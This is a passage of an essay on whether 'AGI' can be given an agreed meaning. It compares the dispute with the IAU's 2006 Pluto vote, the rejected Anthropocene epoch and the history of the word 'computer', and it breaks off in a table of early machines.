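Blili-Hamelin, Graziul and colleagues (2025), in *Stop treating 'AGI' as the north-star goal of AI research*, focus more on researchers' goals. They argue that the shared term gives a false impression that the field agrees on its goals. They list eight meanings of "generality" in machine learning alone, including the variety of tasks a system can perform, the variety of data it can handle, and how well it does on data it has not seen before. A laboratory that promises a "general" system can put off deciding which of these it wants and who would benefit. They call this postponed work "generality debt", after "technical debt", the programmers' term for shortcuts that take more work to fix later.

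They also object to definitions, such as universal intelligence, that present a choice of values as a technical matter. "Intelligence", like "health", implies a view about which abilities are desirable. They want researchers to pursue many specific goals and to give more disciplines and communities a say in choosing them.

A defender of AGI could answer that the field only needs a better definition. Blili-Hamelin and colleagues credit *Levels of AGI* with separating several of the disagreements, and admit that they cannot rule out a successful version. Their main reply is that people now attach so many hopes and fears to the term that even careful researchers who use it will encourage hype. If the field must have one overall goal, they suggest supporting and benefiting human beings, but people would probably disagree about that at least as much as they do about AGI. Their argument is also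 about goals, so it does not settle whether AGI exists.

Helen Toner, a former member of OpenAI's board, thinks the term "AGI" used to be helpful. While every AI system was narrow, it pointed towards something very different, and its vagueness did not matter. She compares it to a cloud, which people can point at from a distance. The best systems are now inside the cloud, where they meet some people's definitions and fall well short of others'.

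Toner suggests that people name the change they have in mind. People worried about an explosion in AI progress could talk about fully automated AI research. Those worried about jobs could talk about AI that adapts as well as humans do, and those worried about human survival could talk about AI that no longer needs people to supply its energy and chips. These terms are clearer than "AGI", though "fully" and "as well as" will need thresholds too. She doesn't expect "AGI" to disappear quickly. Milan observes in *AGI considered harmful* that people keep saying AGI is badly specified and then discuss when it will arrive.

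### Gallie's champions

In *Essentially Contested Concepts* (1956), the philosopher W. B. Gallie held that endless disagreement about the proper use of some concepts is normal, even among people who use them properly. His examples were art, democracy, social justice and adherence to a religion, such as living a Christian life. In his view, people in these disputes have respectable arguments and evidence, but no argument can end the dispute.

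He illustrated this with an imaginary sport, something like skittles, that has no points and no referees. The champions are whichever team plays the game best. One team relies on the speed of its bowling and another on its direction, while others may favour height, swerve or spin. Each team's supporters call it the champions and try to win over everybody else. At any time one team has the largest and loudest following, and the other teams' supporters may admit this without accepting that it plays best.

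If "general intelligence" works like "the champions", a survey or a vote could show which view was most popular without giving the minority any reason to give up its view. Gallie set seven conditions for a concept of this kind, and conceded that none of his examples met them perfectly.

| Gallie's condition | Does "general intelligence" meet it? |
|---|---|
| The concept credits somebody or something with a valued achievement | Mostly. People treat AGI as a triumph for whoever builds it, even if they fear it |
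| The achievement is complex | Yes. Hendrycks and colleagues count ten domains |
| People can rank its parts in different orders without absurdity | Yes. Some put paid work first, others the speed of learning |
| It can change with circumstances in ways nobody can predict | Yes. Physical skill dropped out of many definitions when robots struggled |
| Each side knows that others contest its use, and has some grasp of their criteria | Often among researchers, less so in company announcements |
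| All sides accept the authority of an original example | Loosely. The human mind is the best candidate |
| Competition between the sides plausibly keeps up or develops what the example achieved | Doubtful |

General intelligence might not always meet the condition about valued achievement. People now use the term both to describe abilities and to praise them. Gallie suspected that no purely naturalistic concept, one that describes without praising, could be essentially contested. If scientists found a property that defined general intelligence as proton number defines a chemical element, the concept might become purely naturalistic, and the argument could end.

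Evnine (2014), in *Essentially Contested Concepts and Semantic Externalism*, treats the original example as the key to the theory of essentially contested concepts, although other interpreters play it down. Bowker (2026), in *When I say … essentially contested concept*, describes the example as a common ancestor that each side claims to represent truly. Most definitions of AGI refer back to human abilities, but Legg and Hutter designed their formula to avoid humans altogether, and people who accept the human standard still disagree about which humans to use.

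"General intelligence" fits the last condition least well. Rival schools of artists may produce better art because they compete. Rival ideas of AGI have led researchers to build better tests and perhaps better machines, but it is hard to see how they develop human intelligence, which served as the original example. The term fits better if the example is instead the old project of building a thinking machine. Even then, as Gallie allowed, competition can do more harm than good.

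This weakness matters because Gallie added the last two conditions to distinguish an essentially contested concept from a confused one, where people argue only because they use one word for two things. "General intelligence" meets those two conditions least well, so the AGI dispute could be a confusion of this kind.

Critics have also asked why anyone would join a contest that nobody can win. Pennanen notes in *The Dual Character of Essentially Contested Concepts* that Gallie allowed for temporary agreement for practical reasons. Two companies could therefore agree on a meaning of "AGI" for the length of a contract without claiming it is the right one.

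### Banning the word

Confusions of this kind should show up when the parties state their disagreement without the disputed word. In *Verbal Disputes*, the philosopher David Chalmers calls this the method of elimination. Under his method, the parties must also avoid undisputed synonyms and look for a sentence they still disagree about.

The sentence has to capture part of the original dispute. As a rough check, Chalmers suggests that reasonable parties who came to agree that the sentence was true should also accept the original claim, and that if they came to agree it was false, they should reject the claim. He excludes sentences that affect the dispute only by changing what the word means, such as "astronomers should use words in whatever way is most useful to science".

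Two published positions on AGI suit the test. *AGI is Here*, an online essay, defends a "minimum viable AGI". It concedes that current systems lack bodies and cannot keep learning, but holds that "AGI" gets its meaning from the contrast with narrow AI. On the other side, Todd, in *Do we already have AGI?*, considers a definition that is met when people would prefer to hire an AI over a human for almost any job, and says this is clearly not the case. Some people who claim AGI is here reply that the models have the raw intelligence and only lack the right software around them. Todd answers that some of the gaps look like gaps in skill, and that nobody has built the full system yet.

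Suppose two people who start from roughly these positions discuss the same model but are not allowed to say "AGI", "general intelligence" or "human-level". Their other views are invented for the example.

| Sentence | Claimant | Denier |
|---|---|---|
| The model can do many kinds of intellectual task | True | True |
| Employers would choose it over a person for almost any job today | False | False |
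| It permanently learns from each job it does | False | False |
| By keeping written notes, it could learn a new job over six months as well as a person | True | False |
| Left alone with a firm's accounts for a month, it would make no more serious mistakes than a bookkeeper | True | False |
| With a good enough robot body, it could wire a house | True | False |

The pair agree on the first three rows, although they may well have argued about them when they could still use the word. They disagree on the other three, which concern learning after training, reliability and physical tasks, and they could investigate each of these with a trial. An employer would care about the results whatever anybody called the model.

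It is less certain that these three disagreements were part of the argument about AGI. If all three trials succeeded, the denier might well accept that the model was AGI. If all three failed, the claimant might still call it AGI because it would be much broader than narrow AI. The trials would then answer useful questions without testing the reason for her claim, and the original dispute would be largely verbal. If she would withdraw the claim after three failures, the dispute was largely factual. Chalmers points out that two people can have a verbal dispute over a sentence while another two have a factual dispute over the same sentence. So nobody can say that the argument over AGI is merely verbal for everyone who has it.

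The pair can also use what he calls the subscript gambit. They label the claimant's sense of the term AGI₁ and the denier's AGI₂, and will probably agree that the model is AGI₁ but not AGI₂. They can then ask whether AGI₁ is enough to put many people out of work, which may be what originally worried them.

Some opponents would be harder to help. If the philosophers who argued over the *Nature* article could not say "AGI", they would argue about whether language models are intelligent, and if they could not say "intelligent" either, about whether the models understand anything. The test lets the parties ban one word after another, but Chalmers accepts that they may run out of words. In a language whose only moral term was "good", people forbidden to say it could not express the moral disagreements they still had. He thinks such cases are rare and involve only very basic concepts. "AGI" surely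 does not express such a concept, though some philosophers might say that "understand" does.

### Why people go on arguing

Even a dispute that is entirely about a word can be worth having. Plunkett and Sundell (2013), in *Disagreement and the Semantics of Normative and Evaluative Terms*, discuss an old philosophical example in which a missionary calls meek people good, while the people he visits call fierce warriors good. The two sides may mean different things by "good", but most of us would still say that they disagree and that their disagreement makes sense. Plunkett and Sundell's explanation is that speakers often negotiate how a word should be used while appearing to talk about something else, which they call metalinguistic negotiation.

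Much of the argument over AGI seems to be about which systems deserve the name. A critic who insists that a system must learn on the job to count as AGI may know that the company building it uses a weaker definition. The critic is trying to stop the company from claiming the prestige of the word for a system that cannot learn that way. Chalmers agrees that words can matter in this way and gives the example of "torture", because people judge an act very differently if their community calls it that.

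Marques, in *What Metalinguistic Negotiations Can't Do*, objects that negotiating about a word is neither necessary nor sufficient for a genuine dispute about values. Two people could agree to call a system AGI and still disagree about whether anybody should have built it. They could also argue over the word when no values are at stake. So although the critic and the company have something real to argue about, they might make more progress by directly discussing the prestige or the investment it attracts.

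A different reply concerns vagueness. On the 80,000 Hours Podcast in June 2026, Geoffrey Irving, chief scientist of the research organisation Resolution, compared the question with driving to the Bay Area, the region around San Francisco (Reed, 2026). The region has no sharp edge, so a driver coming from Los Angeles may be unable to say exactly when they arrive. But the Bay Area still exists, and a driver who has parked in the middle of San Francisco has clearly arrived.

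The Bay Area comparison answers the objection that a vague term must be empty. It is a weaker reply to Toner, who accepts that many useful concepts, including love and justice, are fuzzy. She objects that the same system now counts as AGI under some definitions and not under others. Drivers can at least agree that San Francisco is in the Bay Area. The nearest equivalent for AGI would be a system that met every serious definition, and Maudlin would still want to know how it worked.

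People have already tied money, legal rights and expectations to the term AGI. OpenAI and Microsoft made some of their rights depend on it in a contract clause that they later dropped. While the clause was in force, a declaration of AGI could have affected both companies, however informative it was to everyone else. Narayanan and Kapoor themselves say that AI companies have enormous incentives to declare AGI, since part of their market value may rest on promises to build it. According to the AI Now Institute, the promise alone that AGI is near already skews public debates about how AI affects society.

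If critics stopped using the term "AGI", none of this would change, and the people selling the systems would decide what the term means. Companies and lawmakers can use more specific conditions in new documents, but a judge interpreting an older contract cannot replace the term and has to decide what the signatories meant by it.

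## Did a vote settle what a planet is?

In August 2006 members of the International Astronomical Union (IAU) voted for a definition of "planet" that left Pluto out. They were trying to end a category dispute, a disagreement over whether a thing belongs to a class. If a formal decision can end such a dispute, this one should have, because astronomers broadly agreed on Pluto's size, mass and orbit, and the IAU was a recognised international body that had approved names for objects in the sky since 1919.

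### The object nobody could name

When Clyde Tombaugh discovered Pluto in 1930, astronomers assumed it was at least as large as Earth. By 1976 they had lowered their estimate of its mass to about that of Mars, according to *Historical Reflections on the Work of IAU Commission 4 (Ephemerides)* (2015), and Pluto later proved to be smaller than the Moon. From 1992 astronomers also kept finding other icy bodies in the Kuiper Belt, the region beyond Neptune where Pluto orbits.

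Astronomers had reclassified planets before. Soter (2006), in *What is a Planet?*, recalls that they welcomed Ceres in 1801 as a missing planet between Mars and Jupiter. Textbooks listed it and three of its neighbours as planets for four decades. By 1851 astronomers knew of 15 such bodies, which seemed too many to call planets, so they began to number them separately as asteroids.

Pluto had more defenders than Ceres. In 1999 Brian Marsden, who ran the IAU's catalogue of minor bodies, suggested reserving the number 10,000 in it for Pluto, and the IAU's officers received many protests. The Harvard astronomer and historian Gingerich (2007) writes in *Planetary perils in Prague* that they were understandably nervous about the subject afterwards.

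The IAU needed a definition of "planet" to decide how to name a new object. In January 2005, Mike Brown of Caltech discovered a body beyond Pluto that he estimated to be larger than Pluto. (Astronomers now think it is slightly smaller but 27% more massive.) The IAU had different naming conventions for planets and minor bodies, and without a definition it could not decide which to use. The object therefore kept its provisional label, 2003 UB313, according to *The Prague IAU General Assembly, Pluto and the IAU processes* (Ekers, 2019). Ron Ekers was the IAU's president when the object was discovered.

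The IAU first asked its planetary scientists for a definition. Ekers says they agreed on the science but not on social and cultural matters such as Pluto's status, and came back with three options. The IAU could make Pluto the minimum size for a planet, require a planet to dominate its surroundings, or count every round object as a planet. In *Teaching What a Planet Is* (Fraknoi 2006), a member of the group says its 19 members voted 11 to 8 for a definition that kept Pluto and would have added any newly found object with a radius above 1,000 km. This is compatible with Ekers's account, because 11 to 8 is far from a consensus. The IAU members in Prague never got to consider that definition.

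### Eight days in Prague

The IAU's executive then appointed a second committee, with seven members, chaired by Gingerich and including the science writer Dava Sobel. Its instructions were to balance the scientific facts with the need for the public to accept any change.

Gingerich's committee saw two ways to define a planet, by what it is or by where it is. Geologists, who study planets as physical bodies, tend to prefer the first. Dynamicists, who study how bodies move and pull on one another, care more about how a planet dominates its neighbours. The committee chose the first and proposed that a planet is any body that orbits the Sun and has enough gravity to pull itself into a ball. This avoided an arbitrary minimum size, but it would admit Pluto and eventually perhaps 30 or 40 more icy bodies. Gingerich therefore proposed to call the eight from Mercury to Neptune "classical planets"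 and the Pluto-like ones "plutons", which would remove Pluto from the main group but make it the namesake of a new one.

The IAU kept the proposal secret until its General Assembly began, because its officers feared that the press and lobbyists would derail it. Metzger, Grundy and colleagues (2021), in *Moons Are Planets*, point out that the IAU's own bye-laws required it to circulate scientific motions four months ahead. Ekers has since accepted that the secrecy may have been a mistake.

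Members read the proposal in the assembly's newspaper on 16 August, eight days before the vote. The announcement said there were twelve planets, because the chief press officer was sure that reporters would want a number. Gingerich had tried to talk him out of it, since everybody on the committee knew the number would soon be out of date. The twelve included Ceres and Pluto's moon Charon. Charon was included because of a footnote that Gingerich says was not part of his committee's text.

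The committee of the American Astronomical Society's Division for Planetary Sciences had endorsed the proposal, but the dynamicists revolted. Unusually many of them were at the assembly because it was also hosting a symposium on planetary dynamics. One told Ekers that a definition that didn't mention clearing orbits would insult half of all planetary scientists. Gingerich offered them a compromise that defined the planets as the eight bodies that visibly disturb one another's orbits, unlike lightweight bodies with no observable effect. They refused because even Ceres shifts the Earth by a few centimetres, which instruments would one day be able to detect.

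A straw poll then showed that the original text would fail. If it did, the IAU would have to wait three years for its next assembly, so the officers and the dynamicists rewrote the resolution within days. An eyewitness writing for the DPS, the planetary scientists' division, described the scene as "intense, highly charged, and dramatic".

### What the members voted on

Under the definition that passed on 24 August, a planet is a body that

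- orbits the Sun,
- has enough mass for its gravity to make it nearly round, and
- has "cleared the neighbourhood around its orbit".

A body that meets the first two conditions but not the third, and is not a moon, is a "dwarf planet". A footnote names the eight planets.

The definition therefore combines conditions with a list. Metzger and colleagues consider this a mistake, because the list closes a class that the conditions would leave open to new members. They suspect that the drafters wanted conditions in order to look scientific and a list for certainty. The list did prevent some awkward results. Critics soon argued that Mercury and Venus might fail the second condition because they are slightly out of shape, and that the Earth and Jupiter might fail the third because asteroids share or cross their orbits, but applying the conditions that strictly would contradict the list in the footnote.

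Reports of the voting figures conflict. The results that the IAU (2006) published that day clear up most of the confusion.

| Resolution | Purpose | Result |
|---|---|---|
| 5A | Define "planet" and "dwarf planet" | Passed "with a great majority", not counted |
| 5B | Call the eight "classical planets", so that dwarf planets would be planets too | Failed, with 91 in favour and many more against |
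| 6A | Make Pluto the prototype of a new class of bodies beyond Neptune | Passed by 237 to 157, with 17 abstentions |
| 6B | Call that class "plutonian objects" | Failed by 183 to 186 |

Nobody counted the votes on the definition. The often-reported count of 237 to 157 was for a separate resolution, which recognized Pluto as the prototype of a new category of objects. That vote totaled 411 including abstentions, which is probably why some accounts say that 411 people voted on the definition. Scienceline (2015) gives a final vote of 206 to 199, which matches none of the official results.

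The definition certainly passed, but nobody can now establish by how much. Ekers remembers that it passed comfortably. Metzger and colleagues cite witnesses who put the majority at about two to one, but also Gingerich, who recalled a margin of around six votes in 400. He may have been thinking of the vote on "plutonian objects", which was that close. Metzger and colleagues also infer from photographs of the raised cards that the majority was not overwhelming.

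The vote on "classical planets" mattered just as much to Pluto's status. If it had passed, the same three conditions would have defined the classical planets, and Pluto would have remained a planet of another kind. The astronomers who rejected it were deciding how to use a word, since the bodies and their orbits would have been the same either way.

Few of the people affected by the vote took part in it. IAU members had to be in the room to vote. The assembly had 2,412 participants, but only 424 members attended the closing session, according to *IAU Planet Definition* (2008). That was under 5% of the IAU's roughly 9,000 members. Many planetary geologists did not belong to the IAU, and those who did had little reason to travel to Prague for a proposal they had not heard of.

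### How much mass it takes to clear an orbit

The phrase "cleared the neighbourhood" has no number in it. Margot (2015), in *A Quantitative Criterion for Defining Planets*, supplied one. No planet can clear its orbit completely, because asteroids and comets keep wandering in. Margot therefore asked whether a body has enough mass to do the clearing in the time available, and worked it out in these steps:

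1. Each time a small body passes a planet, the planet's gravity gives it a slight kick, which raises or lowers the energy of its orbit. The typical kick is proportional to the planet's mass.
2. The kicks are effectively random, so the energy drifts like a drunkard's walk. Drifting twice as far takes four times as many orbits.
3. To clear its zone, the planet must move small bodies out of the region from which it can gather material. This region is wider for a heavier planet, but only by the cube root of its mass.
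4. Combining these gives the time needed. For a body of *m* Earth masses at *a* astronomical units from the Sun (the Earth is at 1), it is about 1.3 million years × a^(3/2) ÷ m^(4/3).
5. The Sun will shine steadily for about 10 billion years in all. Setting the time to that figure and solving for the mass gives the minimum a planet needs.

The result is

minimum mass ≈ 0.0012 × a^(9/8) Earth masses

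Pluto's average distance from the Sun is 39.5 astronomical units, and 39.5^(9/8) is about 62.5, so Pluto would need at least about 0.075 Earth masses. It has 0.0022, or 3% of the minimum, and would take over a trillion years to clear its zone. Mars, at 1.52 units, needs about 0.0019 Earth masses. It has 0.107, about 55 times the minimum, and could clear its zone in some 50 million years.

Margot's own figures, which use a slightly more precise constant, show how far apart the two groups are.

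| Body | Mass (Earth = 1) | Mass divided by the minimum |
|---|---|---|
| Jupiter | 318 | 40,000 |
| Saturn | 95 | 6,100 |
| Venus | 0.82 | 950 |
| Earth | 1 | 810 |
| Uranus | 14.5 | 420 |
| Neptune | 17.2 | 300 |
| Mercury | 0.055 | 130 |
| Mars | 0.107 | 54 |
| Ceres | 0.00016 | 0.040 |
| Pluto | 0.0022 | 0.028 |
| Eris (2003 UB313) | 0.0028 | 0.020 |

No known body orbiting the Sun has a value between those of Mars and Ceres, which differ by a factor of more than 1,000, so the exact threshold hardly matters. If a planet had only a tenth of the time to clear its orbit, the minimum mass would be about six times higher, but every body in the table would stay in the same group.

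Soter had found the same gap with a different measure, in a paper he submitted on the day the IAU published its first proposal. He divided each body's mass by the combined mass of everything else that shares its orbital zone. Mars scores 5,100 and Ceres one third, a gap of four orders of magnitude. Soter put his threshold at 100, but noted that anything from about 10 to 1,000 would do. Alan Stern, now the best-known defender of Pluto's planethood, had published a theoretical measure with Harold Levison in 2002 that shows a gap of five orders of magnitude. They proposed calling the bodies above the gap "überplanets" and those below it "unterplanets", so that both would be kinds of planet.

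Roundness offers no comparable gap, so the IAU's boundary between dwarf planets and smaller bodies is much less sharp than its boundary between planets and dwarf planets. The rocky asteroid Vesta, 538 km across, is clearly not round, while Saturn's icy moon Mimas looks round at 395 km. Astronomers who want a threshold have to choose one. *The Minimum Mass of Planets, Dwarf Planets, and Planetary-scale Satellites* (Russell, 2025) sets it at 5 × 10²⁰ kg. On Russell's figures, two bodies beyond Neptune fall close to either side of that threshold. Orcus qualifies as a dwarf planet with 5.5 × 10²⁰ kg, but Salacia just misses with no more than 4.9 × 10²⁰ kg.

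In *Quantitative Criteria for Defining Planets*, Margot, Gladman and Yang (2024) checked that they were not seeing the gap only because they expected it. They gave a computer the values for the 18 most massive bodies that orbit the Sun, without saying which were planets, and had it sort the bodies into groups. It put the eight planets in one group and the other ten in another. Several sorting methods produced the same groups.

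But when they used mass alone, two groups and three fitted almost equally well. With three groups, the giant planets separate from the small rocky ones. Someone who cared most about mass could reasonably have put the boundary between Uranus and the Earth. So a gap makes it easy to choose a threshold, but people must first agree what to measure. Both steps are harder for AGI, because the test results described in "The case for agreed criteria" show a clear gap on one benchmark and none on another.

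Stern objects to any criterion based on a body's surroundings, because moving a planet could then turn it into something else. According to Howell (2019), *Should Pluto Be a Planet Again?*, he said at a 2019 debate with Ekers that even the Earth would not qualify at 100 astronomical units. It would qualify under Margot's formula, which sets the minimum at that distance at about a fifth of the Earth's mass, and it would still qualify out to almost 400 units. The objection does hold for a smaller planet such as Mars, which would fail the test in Eris's orbit. Margot and colleagues admit that some astronomers find this troubling, but reply that astronomers already classify many objects by location. They also offer a simpler definition, with a minimum mass of 10²³ kg at any distance, that gives the same eight planets.

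### Who follows the definition

Within weeks, the IAU solved its immediate problem by classing 2003 UB313 as a dwarf planet and accepting Brown's suggestion to name it Eris. By 2012 it had named five dwarf planets. Science textbooks adopted the new definition, and children now learn that there are eight planets.

Planetary scientists were much less willing to accept the definition. Within five days of the vote, more than 300 had signed a petition against it (Pearson, 2026, *Making Pluto a planet again sounds simple. It isn't*). Many still use "planet" for any body large enough to be round and too small to shine as a star. By this geological meaning, the Solar System has over 100 planets, including the Moon. Philip Metzger, a planetary scientist at the University of Central Florida, said of the official definition that when he and his colleagues publish papers, "We pretty much just ignore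 it" (Science News Explores, *Pluto is no longer a planet*).

Metzger and seven co-authors, including Stern, spent five years reading the astronomical literature to show that the geological meaning is also the older one. Galileo saw mountains on the Moon and argued from them that the other planets were worlds like the Earth. The argument worked only if the Moon belonged to the same class as the planets. When he discovered four moons of Jupiter, he announced them as planets. Huygens and Cassini did the same for the moons of Saturn, and Herschel for those of Uranus. According to Metzger and colleagues, astronomers kept teaching until the 1920s that moons are planets.

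In their account, the idea of a few orderly planets circling the Sun came from the nineteenth-century public, who were giving up an Earth-centred universe but wanted to keep its neatness. Professional astronomers took little interest in planets between about 1910 and 1955 and gradually adopted the popular meaning. From about 1960, spacecraft began to show moons with complex geology, and researchers started calling them planets again.

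They also dispute Soter's history of Ceres, arguing that astronomers were still calling asteroids planets in 1930 and had not stopped in the 1850s. According to Scientific American's *Pluto Redux*, Metzger could find only one case in two hundred years of someone classifying a planet by whether it had cleared its orbit.

This is good evidence that the IAU did not just write down what scientists had always meant, but it doesn't show that the geological meaning is the right one. Galileo could not have known which differences between moons and planets would prove important. Margot and colleagues point out that Jupiter's moon Io has volcanoes only because it orbits Jupiter, so a classification that ignores what a body orbits leaves out something basic about it. Several of Metzger's co-authors had also campaigned against the definition for years, so they are not neutral, although readers can check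 the old texts themselves.

Both meanings seem useful. Someone explaining how the Solar System formed needs a word for the few bodies that swept up nearly everything near them, and someone comparing volcanoes or atmospheres needs a word that covers Titan and Pluto as well as Mars. Brusse (2016), in *Planets, pluralism, and conceptual lineage*, argues that the single word "planet" had concealed two or more separate concepts, each useful to science.

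The anthropologist Lisa Messeri thinks this concealment had done some good. As Metzger and colleagues summarise her 2010 article, different groups of astronomers and planetary scientists could discuss their research with one another because nobody had defined the word precisely. She called this shared ground a "trading zone" and argued that the vote disrupted it. Researchers who had never needed to choose between the two meanings now had to. The term "AGI" may have worked the same way while every AI system was narrow, as Toner suggests with her comparison to a cloud.

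The blog post *Pluto is a planet again, or not, who cares* (2014) uses the same article to explain why so many non-scientists were upset. Messeri suggested that the vote showed people that science was less fixed than they had learned at school. Audiences later held rival votes. In 2014 a Harvard audience heard Gingerich and two other speakers and preferred a definition that let Pluto back in. The audience of the 2019 debate between Stern and Ekers voted 130 to 30 in Pluto's favour. Neither vote changed textbooks, because few people think an audience has authority over the word "planet".

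### Naming and classifying

Ekers defends the vote by saying that it was not about science. He argues that scientists need a common language, just as they need synchronised clocks, and that somebody has to arrange it, but that arranging it is not research. In the 2019 debate he said the members had agreed only on "how you name things". If he is right, a vote is as suitable for defining "planet" as it is for setting the boundaries of the constellations, which the IAU also fixed, because conventions, unlike facts, depend on agreement.

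Metzger and colleagues reply that scientific classes are part of scientific theories. Biologists, unlike cooks, count a green bean as a fruit because their theory of plant reproduction groups it with apples and tomatoes. Researchers improve such classes gradually as they learn more, and biologists have argued over what "species" means since at least the 1700s without needing to settle it. A vote stops this process early, makes people defend a side, and teaches the public that scientists settle questions by voting. Metzger and colleagues conclude that nobody should ever vote on a classification.

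They also argue that the IAU didn't need to vote on what a planet is, because it could have changed its procedures to let a committee name 2003 UB313 without first classifying it. They say zoologists already have naming rules that leave scientists free to classify animals as they like.

Metzger and colleagues make the stronger case about what happened in Prague. The members went beyond naming an object when they created a class, stated the conditions for joining it and decided which bodies belonged. But the vote stopped less research than their argument suggests, since Metzger and colleagues still publish using the meaning they prefer. Margot and Soter could measure the gap whether or not anyone voted. In *Pluto and the Platypus*, the philosopher Slater takes a position between the two sides. He argues that astronomers did not discover that Pluto is not a planet, because nothing they found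 beyond Neptune required them to exclude it. He also argues that their choice was not arbitrary, because scientists have standards for judging classifications.

IAU decisions have no legal force, and Ekers wrote that any decision without broad consensus would be ineffective. The vote only partly met that test. Gingerich came to regret the whole attempt. A few months after Prague, he wrote that "planet" was too bound up with culture for the IAU to define, and that the IAU should have defined only subclasses such as "classical planets". An organisation asked to rule on AGI could likewise define narrower terms and leave the popular one alone. It would have less authority than the IAU, which had decades of practice in naming things. The panels that recognised new elements had an easier task than the IAU had or an AGI body would have, because proton number defines an element.

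### The campaign of 2026

In February 2026 Senator Mike Lee of Utah asked President Trump to make Pluto a planet again. Jared Isaacman, the head of NASA, said in an interview before the Artemis II Moon mission that he fully supported the idea, according to Adevărul's *Șeful NASA susține ideea ca Trump să reclasifice Pluto ca planetă*. The actor William Shatner wanted the president to sign an executive order, and Elon Musk backed him.

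On 28 April a senator asked Isaacman about Pluto at a budget hearing. He answered that he was "very much in the camp of 'make Pluto a planet again'" and that NASA was preparing papers to take to the scientific community, according to BGR's *NASA Chief Jared Isaacman Is Fighting To Make Pluto A Planet Again*. Scientists criticised the timing as well as the argument. Wong (2026) notes in *Pluto isn't a planet for the same reason whales aren't fish* that Isaacman was defending a 46% cut to NASA's science budget at the same hearing.

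Isaacman's main reason was that Tombaugh, an American, deserved the credit for discovering a planet. This is irrelevant to either scientific definition, and Tombaugh discovered the same object whatever people call it. The reason also fits badly with Stern's definition, under which Tombaugh would be one of many people to have found a planet. It best suits the old list of nine, which neither side in the scientific dispute wants back. Brown told Pearson that he sees the geological definition as an excuse to restore Pluto, since nobody had talked about that definition before the vote. Metzger's historical evidence counts against Brown's claim, although Pluto probably was a large part of why interest in the definition suddenly grew after 2006.

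A president can tell NASA what to print but cannot instruct the IAU, an international body that by June had shown no sign of wanting to reconsider the matter. The IAU has been slow to consider even friendly amendments. In the winter of 2023–24, Margot and his co-author Brett Gladman sent it a resolution that would have added numerical criteria to the definition and extended it to planets around other stars, which the 2006 text leaves out. The IAU apparently chose not to publish the resolution for comment, and its next General Assembly is in 2027. Members can now vote electronically, a change the IAU made because of the Pluto dispute.

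Pluto was still officially a dwarf planet on 24 August 2026, the vote's twentieth anniversary. The planetary scientist Paul Byrne said that Pluto and all the other dwarf planets are planets (Cooper, 2026, *It's been 20 years since Pluto lost planet status*). He accepted that the debate is partly semantic and that what people call Pluto makes no difference to nature. *20 Years Ago, Pluto Stopped Being A Planet* (IFLScience, 2026) predicted that the political pressure would fail, as earlier pleading had.

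### The epoch that geologists rejected

Geologists, by contrast, voted in 2024 against making the Anthropocene an official epoch. The chemist Paul Crutzen had popularised the word in 2000 for a time in which human activity dominates the Earth. Officially we live in the Holocene, which began about 11,700 years ago when the last ice age ended. A working group spent almost fifteen years preparing the case for a new epoch. It proposed a start in 1952 and a reference point in the mud of Crawford Lake in Canada, where fallout from hydrogen bomb tests left a sharp layer of plutonium.

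There was a clear natural marker in this case too, and the dispute was about whether it marked the right thing. Many geologists thought a 1952 start was far too late, because people had been changing the planet through farming and industry for centuries or millennia. Some preferred to call the Anthropocene an event, like the spread of oxygen in the early atmosphere, because an event can begin at different times in different places.

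The responsible subcommission voted 12 to 4 against adding the Anthropocene to the official geological time scale. Its chair complained that the vote had broken the rules, much as Metzger and colleagues complain about the Prague vote, but the International Union of Geological Sciences upheld the result later that month.

Historians, ecologists, artists and journalists had used the word "Anthropocene" for two decades without waiting for geologists, and they kept using it after geologists decided that a layer of mud in a Canadian lake did not begin a new epoch. They had rarely used the word to mean that layer, so they had no reason to stop. The union itself said that the term would remain in use and called it an invaluable description of human impact on the Earth.

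The planet vote changed ordinary speech more than the Anthropocene vote did, partly because teachers and publishers had to state how many planets there are and were used to taking the number from astronomers. Few people who used the word "Anthropocene" relied on the geological time scale in that way. Companies, investors and journalists who say "AGI" do not rely on a scientific body to define it either. If a panel of researchers ruled that no existing system qualifies, its members would probably write more carefully, but a company that had already announced AGI could keep making that claim.

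## How the meaning of "computer" was settled

Engineers built and sold computers for decades without an agreed definition, and no organisation ever voted on one. Meanwhile, historians argued about which machine was the first computer, and philosophers argued about which physical objects compute. The word's history is a good test of whether a field needs an agreed definition of its central object before it can decide what counts as an example.

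### From a job to a machine

For more than three centuries, a computer was a person who calculated. Observatories employed computers to prepare tables of the Moon's position, and armies used them to work out where shells would land. Hsu (2016), in *The Neverending Quest for "Firsts"*, writes that before the 1950s the word meant someone who worked in a team to solve equations.

Turing's papers show this change in meaning. In his 1936 description of an abstract computing machine, "the computer" was a man working on squared paper. By 1950 Turing was writing "human computer" when he meant a person, and he explained digital computers as machines meant to do whatever a human computer could do.

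A few people did propose definitions. In a 1945 report, the American engineer George Stibitz said he would call the machines "computers" and the people "operators". Nobody had to follow his report, and for years people used "computer" and "calculator" for much the same machines. The C in ENIAC, which the University of Pennsylvania built for the US Army, stands for "Computer", but the C in EDSAC, a more modern machine that started work in Cambridge in 1949, stands for "Calculator".

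The meaning of "computer" changed because machines took over the arithmetic that people used to do. Kathleen McNulty worked as a computer during the Second World War, calculating trajectories by hand, and in 1946 she was plugging in the wires that set up ENIAC for new problems. As fewer people had the job of computer, speakers had less and less use for the old meaning.

Nobody needed a theory to see that the machines deserved the name, because they did the same work as the people and anyone could compare the results. The British scientist Douglas Hartree checked ENIAC's answers in 1946 against solutions he had already worked out by hand. It is harder to check a claim of AGI in this way, since people disagree about which work the machine would have to do. (Turing expected usage to shift for "thinking" as well, where there is no table of answers to check.)

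### Five candidates for the first computer

Several machines of the 1940s had some features of a modern computer but lacked others. An electronic machine calculates with vacuum tubes or transistors, which have no moving parts, while an electromechanical one uses relays, which are switches that physically open and close. A digital machine represents numbers as separate digits, while an analog machine represents them as a continuous quantity such as a voltage.

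| Machine | Electronic | Digital | Programmable | General-purpose | Program held in memory |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Z3, Berlin, 1941 | No, relays | Yes | Yes, by punched film | Largely | No |
| Atanasoff–Berry computer (ABC), Iowa, 1942 | Arithmetic only | Yes | No | No | No |
| Colossus, Bletchley Park, 1944 | Yes | Yes | Partly, by switches and plugs | No | No |
| ENIAC, Philadelphia, 1945 | Yes | Yes | Yes, by rewiring | Yes | Not until 1948, and then in hand-set switches |
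| Manchester Baby, 1948 | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes, though tiny | Yes |

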